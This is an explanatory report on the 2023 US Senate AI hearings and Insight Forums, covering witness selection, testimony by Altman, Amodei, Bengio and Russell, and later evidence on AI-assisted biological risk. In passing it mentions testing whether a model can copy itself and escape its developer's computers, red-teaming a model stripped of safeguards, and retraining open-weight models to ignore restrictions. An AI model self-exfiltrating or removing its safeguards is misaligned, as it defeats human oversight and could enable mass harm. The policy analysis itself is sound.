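# AI Safety Researchers Before the US Senate in 2023: The Judiciary Hearings and the AI Insight Forums

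## Background: how Senate hearings and the Insight Forums work, and what happened in 2023

In 2023, several scientists and company heads told the United States Senate that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and asked for laws to prevent one. Some testified publicly and under oath before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The witnesses at its 25 July hearing were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Others, along with Bengio and Russell, spoke at the AI Insight Forums, nine closed-door meetings that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer convened between September and December. The subject was new to most senators; OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT only in November 2022.

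Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm as severe as mass death or human extinction. Such harm could come from people who misuse AI, for example to design a biological weapon, or from loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system whose actions harm them. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Many people in the field quote a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity.

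### How a hearing works

Senate committees examine policy and draft bills in their own fields, and delegate some of that work to subcommittees. A chair from the majority party presides, and the ranking member leads the minority side. In 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member. Senators use hearings to collect information and build a public record on which they can later base a bill.

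Most of a witness's argument reaches the senators in writing. According to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, witnesses must generally file written testimony at least a day ahead, and committees seldom limit its length. The witness then reads a short summary aloud. Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath when the subject is legislation, but the Judiciary Committee customarily swears in every witness, so its AI witnesses in 2023 could be prosecuted for perjury if they knowingly lied.

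Senators then ask questions in timed rounds, commonly alternating between the parties in order of seniority. Several committees allow each senator five minutes; Blumenthal allowed seven at the first AI hearing. That is little time for a technical subject, and senators often send further questions afterwards, which witnesses can answer in writing. The committee must put a transcript or recording of an open hearing online within 21 business days. It usually prints a full record later, with the written statements, the later answers and any documents that senators submit. The record of the first AI hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), is more than 1,480 pages long, mostly because Blumenthal submitted a report of over 1,200 pages.

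### How an Insight Forum differs

Schumer hosted the Insight Forums with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and other senators could attend. The forums were not committee meetings, so the rules above did not apply, and nobody took an oath. At the forum of 6 December on "doomsday scenarios", 17 guests shared two hours, compared with three witnesses at the July hearing. Guests could submit written statements, but the Senate published no transcript, so most of what outsiders know about the discussion comes from people who attended.

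### The year in dates

The public argument began in March, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio and Russell were among the lead signatories, with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by December the letter had nearly 34,000 signatures, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running account for the news site Tech Policy Press.

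| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter. |
| 16 May | The Judiciary subcommittee hears Sam Altman of OpenAI, Gary Marcus of New York University and Christina Montgomery of IBM. |
| 30 May | Hundreds of scientists and executives sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. |
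| 21 June | Schumer announces his SAFE Innovation Framework. |
| 21 July | Seven companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, give the White House voluntary commitments on managing the risks of AI. |
| 25 July | The subcommittee hears Amodei, Bengio and Russell ("Principles for Regulation"). |
| 12 September | The subcommittee holds a third hearing ("Legislating on Artificial Intelligence"). |
| 13 September | Schumer opens the first Insight Forum. |
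| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. |
| 6 December | The last two forums take place, on doomsday scenarios and on national security. |

Schumer's framework set out aims but contained no draft law. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (by which he meant democratic values) and explainability (the ability to find out why an AI system gave a particular answer). He wanted these four aims to serve a fifth, innovation. He announced the forums along with the framework, saying that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" could not keep up. Miller records that "guarding against doomsday scenarios" was on his list of topics from the start, so the December forum was not added later as a concession to people worried about extinction.

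Other Senate panels besides the Judiciary subcommittee also held hearings on AI in 2023. *The Future is Here* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts the July hearing as the full committee's fifth on AI that year. Jason Matheny, president of the research institute RAND, told the Senate Homeland Security Committee on 8 March, before the pause letter, that the country was unprepared for AI that could help design advanced biological weapons. In September, his colleague Jeff Alstott testified to one of that committee's subcommittees on how the government should prepare for threats from advanced technologies, including AI. Both men approached AI from national security, a field more familiar with the threat of engineered pathogens than with that of machines that resist their operators.

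### The hearing of 16 May

Thirteen senators attended the first hearing, four of them from outside the subcommittee. Blumenthal opened it by playing a recording that sounded like him. A program had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the text. He pointed out that the same tools could have produced an endorsement of Vladimir Putin. He then listed disinformation, impersonation fraud, housing discrimination and the harassment of women as harms he considered already present. He and several colleagues compared AI to social media, which they believed Congress had failed to regulate while it still could.

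Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, surprised them by asking for regulation. Richard Durbin, the chair of the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". What Altman wanted was licensing, a rule that a company must have government permission before it develops or releases certain AI systems. He gave the fullest version when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. As Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded the reply for Tech Policy Press, it had these parts:

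- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
- A model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
- Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

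Such a scheme depends on where the threshold is set, and Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman on it. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computation that goes into a model, with a limit that regulators could move as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman offered two off the cuff: the ability to manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. Altman did not want to burden small companies, independent researchers or open-source developers. Open-source developers publish what are now more precisely called open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

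When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that a licensing scheme could cover such a vast field, Altman conceded that the models of 2023 did not need one. He wanted it ready for when AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Most of the senators' questions, however, were about present dangers.

Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience and a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, backed a cabinet-level agency. He took the Food and Drug Administration as his model. A company would have to show that a system's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it to, say, a hundred million people, and the agency could recall it afterwards. He also proposed an international research body for AI safety, modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

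Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with both men. She argued for "precision regulation", in which existing regulators could govern particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had just compared AI to nuclear power stations, which need a licence to be built, and he would not accept her answer. She told him she did not think the country needed a new agency, though some AI tools might need a licence.

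Hirono saw a problem with Montgomery's approach of regulating uses. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so the same system that writes a joke can write material for election fraud. The problem is greater for catastrophic risk, because a rule on uses takes effect only once somebody uses a system, and a model that can copy itself off its developer's computers might do harm before then. Montgomery did have a fair point that a new agency would take years to build, and she did not want the wait to delay action on harms that were already happening.

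Senators and witnesses also raised doubts about licensing that persisted after the hearing. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is meant to restrain, if the rules were so burdensome that only the largest developers could comply. Hawley thought agencies were normally captured and preferred to let people who had been harmed sue the companies. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, did not object to an agency in principle, but said the companies would "run circles around" one that lacked money and scientific expertise. Altman responded to the concern about capture by saying that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Only a small number of companies could afford to train frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and he saw some benefit in that because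 a regulator would have fewer companies to watch.

It is hard to say how firmly Altman held these positions. On 8 May 2025 he and other technology executives testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of that session describes them as urging a hands-off approach and calls this a notable shift for Altman in particular. His 2023 testimony shows what OpenAI was willing to endorse when no licensing bill was close to passing.

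The hearing produced very little on catastrophe itself, and one odd exchange helps explain why. Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then said Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

The remark opens the argument in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 post on Altman's blog that predates OpenAI, and was not about jobs. In the next sentence he compared superhuman AI with an engineered virus, which he thought more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human in the way that such an AI could. Altman did not correct the senator. He spoke optimistically about employment and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus broke in to say that he did not believe jobs were Altman's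 worst fear, and that Altman had still not told the senators what was. In his second answer, Altman said that his industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", but he did not say how, and Blumenthal did not ask.

No other senator pursued the risk of extinction much further. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, but only as a preface to his request for reforms, and nobody discussed whether this was plausible. Near the end, Hawley listed the risks he had heard about: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He did not mention extinction. He then asked about the pause letter. Marcus, who had signed it, said he had done so "spiritually, not literally" and would rather pause the mass release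 of untested systems than pause research. Altman rejected a pause of fixed length in favour of safety standards and audits, and said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Blumenthal warned against a pause because the country's adversaries would move ahead regardless. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, thought a pause would not happen because nobody could enforce it and the developers were in a race.

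By the end of the hearing, two of the three witnesses and several senators of both parties had supported the idea of a licensing agency, but they had barely examined the danger that was supposed to justify it. Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks", though he did not think AI had reached that stage and guessed that AGI might be 50 years off. Altman said it was right to have spent most of the day on current risks, but that the Senate should also discuss how to confront more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal agreed that the danger could be closer than many people appreciated. He had already promised more hearings, with industry leaders, experts and academics. The three witnesses who testified before him ten weeks later had all signed the extinction statement of 30 May.

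## How the witnesses and forum participants were chosen

A Senate committee hears only from people it has invited. According to the Congressional Research Service, committee staff look for suitable people and often interview them before the chair sends a formal invitation letter. Most people accept, because testifying lets them publicise their views on a policy question. The committee can subpoena anyone who refuses, though committees mostly do that in investigations.

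The two parties usually agree on the witness list informally. The minority party's members on a committee can also demand at least one day of hearings with witnesses of their own choice, but they rarely use that right. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they are free to invite only people who hold a particular view, as happened in July on the subject of catastrophic risk.

### The July panel

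Blumenthal and Hawley chose the July witnesses with their staffs. Hawley's opening remarks suggest that Blumenthal's side did most of the work, since he thanked the chair's staff and said that such hearings took a lot of effort to put together. The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record lists the subcommittee's chief counsel on each side, David Stoopler for the Democrats and John Ehrett for the Republicans. It does not show who first proposed Amodei, Bengio or Russell.

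Dario Amodei testified first. He had been vice-president of research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but has also committed itself to a stated public purpose. Its chatbot, Claude, competed with ChatGPT, and the company had released a new version that month. Amodei had also done alignment research. He co-wrote a 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences, a method in which people compare a system's outputs and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. Developers later used this method to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive.

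Amodei feared a catastrophe, yet he ran a company that built frontier models. Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan (2023), explained the reasoning to senators that December in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*. He wrote that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers needed such systems to study them. Kaplan admitted that this forced "a difficult trade-off", because the same work could speed up the release of dangerous technology. The argument is also convenient for a company that sells access to large models. Amodei was the only July witness who ran such a company, and Google owned part of it.

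Yoshua Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, one of three AI research centres that the Canadian government funded. He had spent his career helping develop the technology he warned about, deep learning, in which a computer learns from examples by adjusting a network of many simple connected units. Nearly all the AI systems senators discussed in 2023 used deep learning. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and journalists often called him one of the "godfathers of AI".

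Stuart Russell studied physics at Oxford and earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986. He then moved to Berkeley, where he had chaired the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences and directed the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to build AI that stays beneficial to people. He had been an adjunct professor of neurological surgery at the University of California, San Francisco. Of the three, he had the longest involvement in regulation. Blumenthal credited his publications and testimony with shaping the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a draft.

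The senators said little in public about why they picked these three witnesses. In their announcement, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2023), they promised "academic and industry leaders" and presented the hearing as a continuation of the one in May with Altman. At the hearing, Blumenthal called the panel one of the most distinguished he had seen in his 12 years in Congress. He cited Anthropic's founding goal of making AI that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", Bengio's research and Russell's influence on regulation. These are reasons to consider the witnesses well qualified, but they don't explain why he preferred them to other qualified people.

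Journalists offered their own explanations for the choice of witnesses. Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023), a preview published on the morning of the hearing, interpreted Amodei's invitation as a sign that senators wanted to be cautious without hampering innovation, since Anthropic had been slower than OpenAI to release products. It also noted that a New York Times article had called the company the "White-Hot Center of AI Doomerism". The preview labelled its interpretation as opinion and did not attribute it to anyone in the senators' offices.

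All three witnesses on the July panel had signed the extinction statement, and none doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. The panel also included no one to argue against strong regulation, whereas in May Montgomery had opposed creating a new agency.

The most likely explanation is that Blumenthal and Hawley were no longer asking whether to regulate AI. Blumenthal said that the goal was to "write real laws, enforceable laws", and that he had already concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency. Hawley had published principles in June that included licensing. A witness who thought the danger was imaginary would have had little to offer them on how to design a law. Blumenthal also called the witnesses' views "objective, fact-based" and said that reading them had reinforced people's nightmares about AI, so he did not treat the testimony as one side of a dispute.

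The panel had no sceptical computer scientist to ask how Amodei arrived at his forecasts, or whether Bengio's loss-of-control scenarios followed from anything that existing systems did. That left the questioning to senators, few of whom had any technical training and each of whom had only minutes. The panel also lacked a specialist in most of the subjects the senators said they cared about. Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and only the last was close to what the three witnesses had come to discuss.

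### Who came to the forums

Schumer did not have to follow any committee's practice in choosing guests for the forums. Axios (2023) reported on the eve of the first forum that he had picked his three co-hosts himself. The Office of Senator Heinrich described the four as a working group that had met every couple of weeks since June. They shared the organising. Schumer told his co-hosts at the sixth forum that "you and your staffs have been incredible partners" (Vote Smart, *Statements From The Sixth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), and he thanked their staffs again at the doomsday forum.

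The four senators later described what they had been looking for. In the policy roadmap that they published in 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, they wrote that they wanted three kinds of participant at every forum:

- companies that develop or use AI, from start-ups to established firms
- suppliers of the hardware and software on which AI depends
- academics and civil society, including think tanks, unions and civil rights leaders

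They also wanted experts to "challenge each other's perspectives", but the July panelists could hardly do that on whether the danger was real. Schumer told the sixth forum that assembling a balanced group had been "a top priority".

The first forum looked unbalanced to many outsiders. The trade association CDIA compiled a list of 22 guests from news accounts. Ten of them ran or represented technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Two more, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, had run Microsoft and Google. These 12 make up 55 per cent of the list, slightly below Miller's figure of around 60 per cent. The difference may be due to how one classifies guests such as Eric Fanning, who headed the aerospace industry's trade association. The remaining nine were three union presidents, two civil rights leaders,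 three researchers and critics of the industry, and the head of the film studios' association.

Before the forum opened, Fortune (2023) reported complaints that the Senate was taking advice mainly from executives who stood to profit from AI. The campaign group Fight for the Future told Axios that it wanted more human rights organisations led by Black, brown, disabled and queer people. More than 70 artists who used generative AI wrote to Schumer asking him to hear their views. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth forum, told Miller that she was unhappy with the first guest list but glad that later ones were more diverse.

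Miller's attendance lists largely support her. By the end of the sixth forum, industry's share of participants had fallen to about two-fifths (44 of 108), while nearly 40 participants had come from civil society and 14 from universities. Thirteen of the 127 people on the lists for the first seven forums represented unions. Industry's share rose sharply again at the ninth forum, on national security, where technology and defence companies dominated and only two civil society groups and one union took part.

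| Forum | Date in 2023 | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural forum | 13 September | 22 |
| 2. Innovation | 24 October | 21 |
| 3. Workforce | 1 November | 15 |
| 4. High-impact uses of AI | 1 November | 16 |
| 5. Elections and democracy | 8 November | 18 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 8 November | 16 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 29 November | 19 |
| 8. Doomsday scenarios | 6 December | 17 |
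| 9. National security | 6 December | 21 |

These numbers add up to 165, but some people came twice. Miller writes that Schmidt was one of only two speakers to attend more than one forum. The lists show at least four:

- Schmidt, Fanning and Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, appear in CDIA's list for the first forum and again in the Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.
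- Amanda Ballantyne, who directed the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, appears in the Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* and in Miller's own list for the eighth.

Ballantyne's second visit is slightly less certain. The Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* includes statements from 15 participants, but none from her or from Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University. But a participant could attend without submitting a statement, and Axios had named Ballantyne as a featured guest about two days beforehand. If all four came twice, 161 different people took part in the forums, which fits the senators' total of "more than 150 experts".

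Some organisations sent a different person each time, so counting individuals overstates the range of guests. Microsoft had someone at four forums, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank wary of heavy regulation, had someone at three. Across the hearings and forums, Anthropic sent Amodei in July, Clark in September and Kaplan in December. Altman spoke at both the May hearing and the first forum, and Bengio and Russell spoke at both the July hearing and the doomsday forum.

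Few people whose main concern was catastrophe took part before December. The clearest example was Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who helped write the pause letter and whom Schumer invited to the second forum, on innovation. Schumer included the subject but gave most of the forums to jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and other matters on which senators already had bills or voters' complaints to deal with.

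### The guests at the doomsday forum

For the eighth forum, the four senators invited people who disagreed about whether the subject deserved a meeting. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at ITIF, told Axios beforehand that policymakers should not let "dogmatic narratives" about godlike AI drown out good-faith work on risk. The senators also invited Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long studied the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. He warned in his statement that developers would soon build systems that outperformed people at most tasks, without understanding how those systems worked.

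The table sorts the 17 participants by employer. It also lists six participants' positions on extinction risk, taken from Miller's interviews, Kaplan's statement and the extinction statement that Bengio and Russell signed.

| Employer | Participants | Position on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Jared Kaplan (Anthropic); Aleksander Mądry (OpenAI) | Kaplan: future systems could cause large-scale devastation; those of 2023 were no imminent concern |
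| Investment firms | Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz); Andrew Ng (AI Fund) | – |
| Other companies | Vijay Balasubramaniyan (Pindrop); Rocco Casagrande (Gryphon Scientific); Robert Playter (Boston Dynamics) | – |
| Universities | Yoshua Bengio (Montréal); Huey-Meei Chang (Georgetown); Renée Cummings (Virginia); Stuart Russell (Berkeley); Alexander Titus (Southern California) | Bengio and Russell: a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Russell would not give a probability |
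| Non-profits and think tanks | Okezue Bell (Fidutam); Malo Bourgon (MIRI); Janet Haven (Data & Society); Hodan Omaar (ITIF) | Bourgon: a probability in double digits. Omaar: comparable to other hypothetical, unproven risks. Bell: present harms could grow into existential ones |
| Unions | Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO) | – |

Seven of the 17 participants in the meeting about extinction worked for companies or investment firms. That is 41 per cent, almost exactly industry's share of the first six forums. Several of the others specialised in present harms, such as Haven, whose institute studies the social effects of data and automation. Scientists who thought extinction a serious possibility were therefore a minority.

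Russell told Miller that several participants put their p(doom) at zero, and that nearly all of them had a financial interest in AI. None of the six positions in the table amounts to zero, so those participants must have been mostly or entirely among the other eleven.

The senators selected guests for the variety of their employers, which exposed them to a disagreement they had not heard from Blumenthal and Hawley's witnesses in July. But inviting every sector did not guarantee that anybody present could settle a technical question. Pindrop detects fraudulent voices and Boston Dynamics makes robots, and neither company's work has much bearing on whether people could lose control of a system far more intelligent than themselves. With so many guests, each had only about seven minutes.

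### The fellows in congressional offices

In October 2023, between the first and second forums, a Politico report raised the possibility that outside money had shaped the Senate's thinking about AI. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation backed by Silicon Valley billionaires and with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and influential think tanks. Lazzaro described this as covert influence.

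The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then about a year old. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon trained people with technical expertise, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helped them find one- or two-year placements. Hosts included Senate offices, congressional committees, the Department of Defense, RAND and the Brookings Institution. The Chronicle reported that Open Philanthropy was Horizon's initial funder and an early backer of OpenAI.

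Congress lacks technical staff, and the Chronicle presented Horizon as an answer to that shortage. Lawmakers had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy, and Horizon wanted to prevent a repeat by supplying public servants who understood the next technologies. An office that takes a fellow gets an expert it could not otherwise afford.

Tim Stretton, who directs work on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He described the arrangement as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress, where they might write the laws governing the industry.

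Stretton's objection treats two kinds of interest as one. A company that pays for a staff member may want rules that protect its profits. Open Philanthropy funded work on catastrophic risk, and the simpler worry is that its fellows would encourage senators to rank that risk above others. The two interests are hard to separate because Open Philanthropy had links to OpenAI and Anthropic, which warned of catastrophe and also stood to gain from regulatory capture. But a fellow could have influenced an office's priorities without serving either company.

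No public record shows that a fellow picked a witness for the July hearing or a guest for any forum. A fellow in the right office could easily have suggested names, since finding and interviewing witnesses is ordinary staff work. According to the Examiner, RAND's Jason Matheny, who testified before the Senate that March, sat at one point on Horizon's advisory board, but that shows only a link between one witness and the fellowship programme.

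The choice of witnesses for the July panel also makes sense without any influence from the fellows. Bengio and Russell were among the best-known signatories of the pause letter, and Anthropic was one of the most prominent choices for a senator who wanted a second AI company after OpenAI. The forum lists also fit poorly with the idea that someone was secretly favouring people worried about extinction. Chief executives filled the first forum, and many seats at the doomsday forum went to people with other concerns.

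Much about how both groups were chosen remains unknown. No public record shows who first suggested any of the three July witnesses, whom the staffs considered and rejected, whether anyone declined, or whether Hawley asked for a different panel. For the forums, the four senators published their general aims and the names of those who came, but not which office nominated whom or whether companies and campaign groups lobbied for places. The senators may not always have chosen the individual. At the first forum, Schumer asked guests who could not stay for the afternoon to send a high-ranking deputy, so he seems to have regarded some seats as belonging to the organisation. Either Anthropic or the senators may have chosen Kaplan to attend in December.

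## What the three July witnesses warned of, and how the warnings compare with later evidence

The witnesses at the July hearing agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe, but each argued for it differently. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, forecast one kind of misuse based on a study by his own company. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, was mainly worried that AI as capable as people might arrive much sooner than he had once believed, and before anyone knew how to control it. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, argued that the usual way of building AI would lead to loss of control if the machines became capable enough, but he did not predict when that might happen.

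More than three years after the hearing, some of the periods the witnesses named have ended. The table lists them, along with one from *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which Bengio wrote for a federal advisory meeting nine days after the hearing.

| Warning | Witness | Period given in 2023 | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can supply all the missing expertise for a large biological attack | Amodei | Two to three years | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
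| Misuse of AI directly threatens democracy and national security | Bengio | One to three years | August 2024 to August 2026 |
| Truly autonomous AI becomes dangerous | Senate Judiciary Committee (Amodei's answers) | Longer than two to three years, but perhaps not by much | From about 2026 |
| People lose control of an AI system | Bengio | As little as a few years | From about 2026 |
| AI matches people at most mental tasks | Bengio | A few years to a couple of decades | About 2026 to 2043 |
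| AGI | Russell | None | – |

### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. The short-term risks were bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, which existing systems already caused or soon would. Over the medium term, the next two to three years, he expected AI to become so much better at science and engineering that people could misuse it for large-scale destruction. The long-term risks would come from AI that acts on its own, and might include a threat to humanity as a whole. He called these long-term risks "at least potentially real" but thought them too abstract for lawmakers to tackle directly, and suggested treating nearer dangers as practice for them. He therefore concentrated on medium-term risks, especially in biology.

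His forecast depended on how fast AI was improving. As a rough measure of an AI system's power, he proposed multiplying the number of chips used to train it by their speed and by the efficiency of the training algorithms. He wrote that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about once a year. Together, these rates would multiply a system's power by about 6 to 20 each year, or by about 30 to 8,000 over two to three years.

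Such a wide range is little help in predicting when a model would reach a particular ability. The measure also counts only what goes into a model, so to make a forecast about weapons, a senator would have needed evidence of what existing models could already do in biology and how quickly that was changing.

Amodei described a study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts over the previous six months. Some steps in producing a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and he told the senators that this helped keep the country safe from attack. The researchers tested whether AI could supply that knowledge and found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from these results, Amodei wrote that there was a "substantial risk" that in two to three years AI would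 fill in all the missing pieces, giving many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

The subcommittee could not check any of this. Amodei described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. He did not tell them in writing how many steps the experts had tested, how often the model got one right, or how the experts judged its answers. He also gave no results for people who had used only the internet and a library. He said Anthropic had briefed government officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting", but did not name them.

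Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, a summary dated the day after the hearing, reports that the company spent more than 150 hours with the experts, or about six hours a week over six months. The experts tried to extract harmful information from a version of the model that lacked the public version's monitoring and blocking tools. Anthropic treated the detailed findings as sensitive, which was reasonable because a full account of what the model got right could have helped an attacker. But the senators therefore had to trust a company with a commercial interest in how they regulated its industry.

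The other two witnesses, Bengio and Russell, both relied on the same paper for outside evidence on biology. It described an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots gave students, within an hour, what was in the paper's words "accessible expertise relevant to inflicting mass death". The exercise did not test whether the students could have acted on the answers. Russell also cited researchers who had easily made a drug-discovery program propose toxic compounds, but that program was not a chatbot.

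Amodei's written forecast applied only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", but he left that condition out of the summary he read aloud to the senators. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he told them near the end of the hearing to aim for 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". Without something to restrain AI systems by then, he said, "we're going to have a really bad time".

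### Biological risk since the hearing

RAND (2024) made the comparison that Amodei had not provided. It asked teams of researchers to play hostile groups planning a biological attack. Some teams, chosen at random, could use a language model as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. A panel of experts scored each plan, and the two groups' scores showed no statistically significant difference with the models of summer 2023. This fits Amodei's description of those models as unreliable, but it is not evidence for or against his extrapolation.

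The evidence had shifted by 2025. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* describes small controlled studies of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on weapons-related tasks. In one, novices with the model did somewhat better than those without it. Even the best plan from someone with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world, and the experts who probed the model reached mixed conclusions.

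Two months after its work on that model appeared, Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the danger. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, designed for models that could help people with a basic technical education make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July, almost two years after the hearing, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology. Both companies acted as a precaution, without having shown that their models could give a novice that much help, and added filters and monitoring to block dangerous requests.

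A year later Anthropic made a stronger claim about a more capable model. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This claim concerns well-resourced groups, whereas Amodei had warned that AI would let many more people attempt an attack. The company was also evaluating its own model, as it had in 2023.

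The best test of whether AI helps beginners with practical work is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group did (four people and five, if the groups were almost equal in size). The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin.

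The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, but it is strong evidence against a large one, at least for complete beginners using the models of that summer. The main obstacle seems to have been practical skill, since people may be unable to carry out a procedure even when a chatbot explains it correctly. Amodei's account focused on missing knowledge and largely passed over this obstacle.

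Amodei's forecast was therefore partly right. Models got better at the work he described, and within two years his company and its main rival were both treating the danger as serious enough to need special safeguards. No public evidence supports his stronger claim, that AI could fill in all the missing pieces by mid-2026 and greatly widen the range of possible attackers. The trial is evidence against it for novices using mid-2025 models. Nobody had published a comparable trial of a 2026 model by October 2026.

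The condition in his written testimony makes his forecast harder to judge. The leading companies did put guardrails in place, so the record since 2023 does not show what would have happened without them. Their guardrails also do little to prevent the misuse of open-weight models, which users can retrain to ignore restrictions.

Amodei gave cybersecurity much less attention than biology in July 2023. He listed it among the fields that worried him and suspected that AI could help attackers there in much the same way. Developers' own risk ratings later reached a higher level for cybersecurity than for biology. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework.

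### Bengio's timelines and four factors

Before ChatGPT, Bengio had thought AI would take between a few decades and a century to match people at most mental tasks. In July 2023 he estimated "a few years to a couple of decades" in writing, and "a few years or decades" at the hearing. He was most worried that it might take only about five years, because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need longer to prepare.

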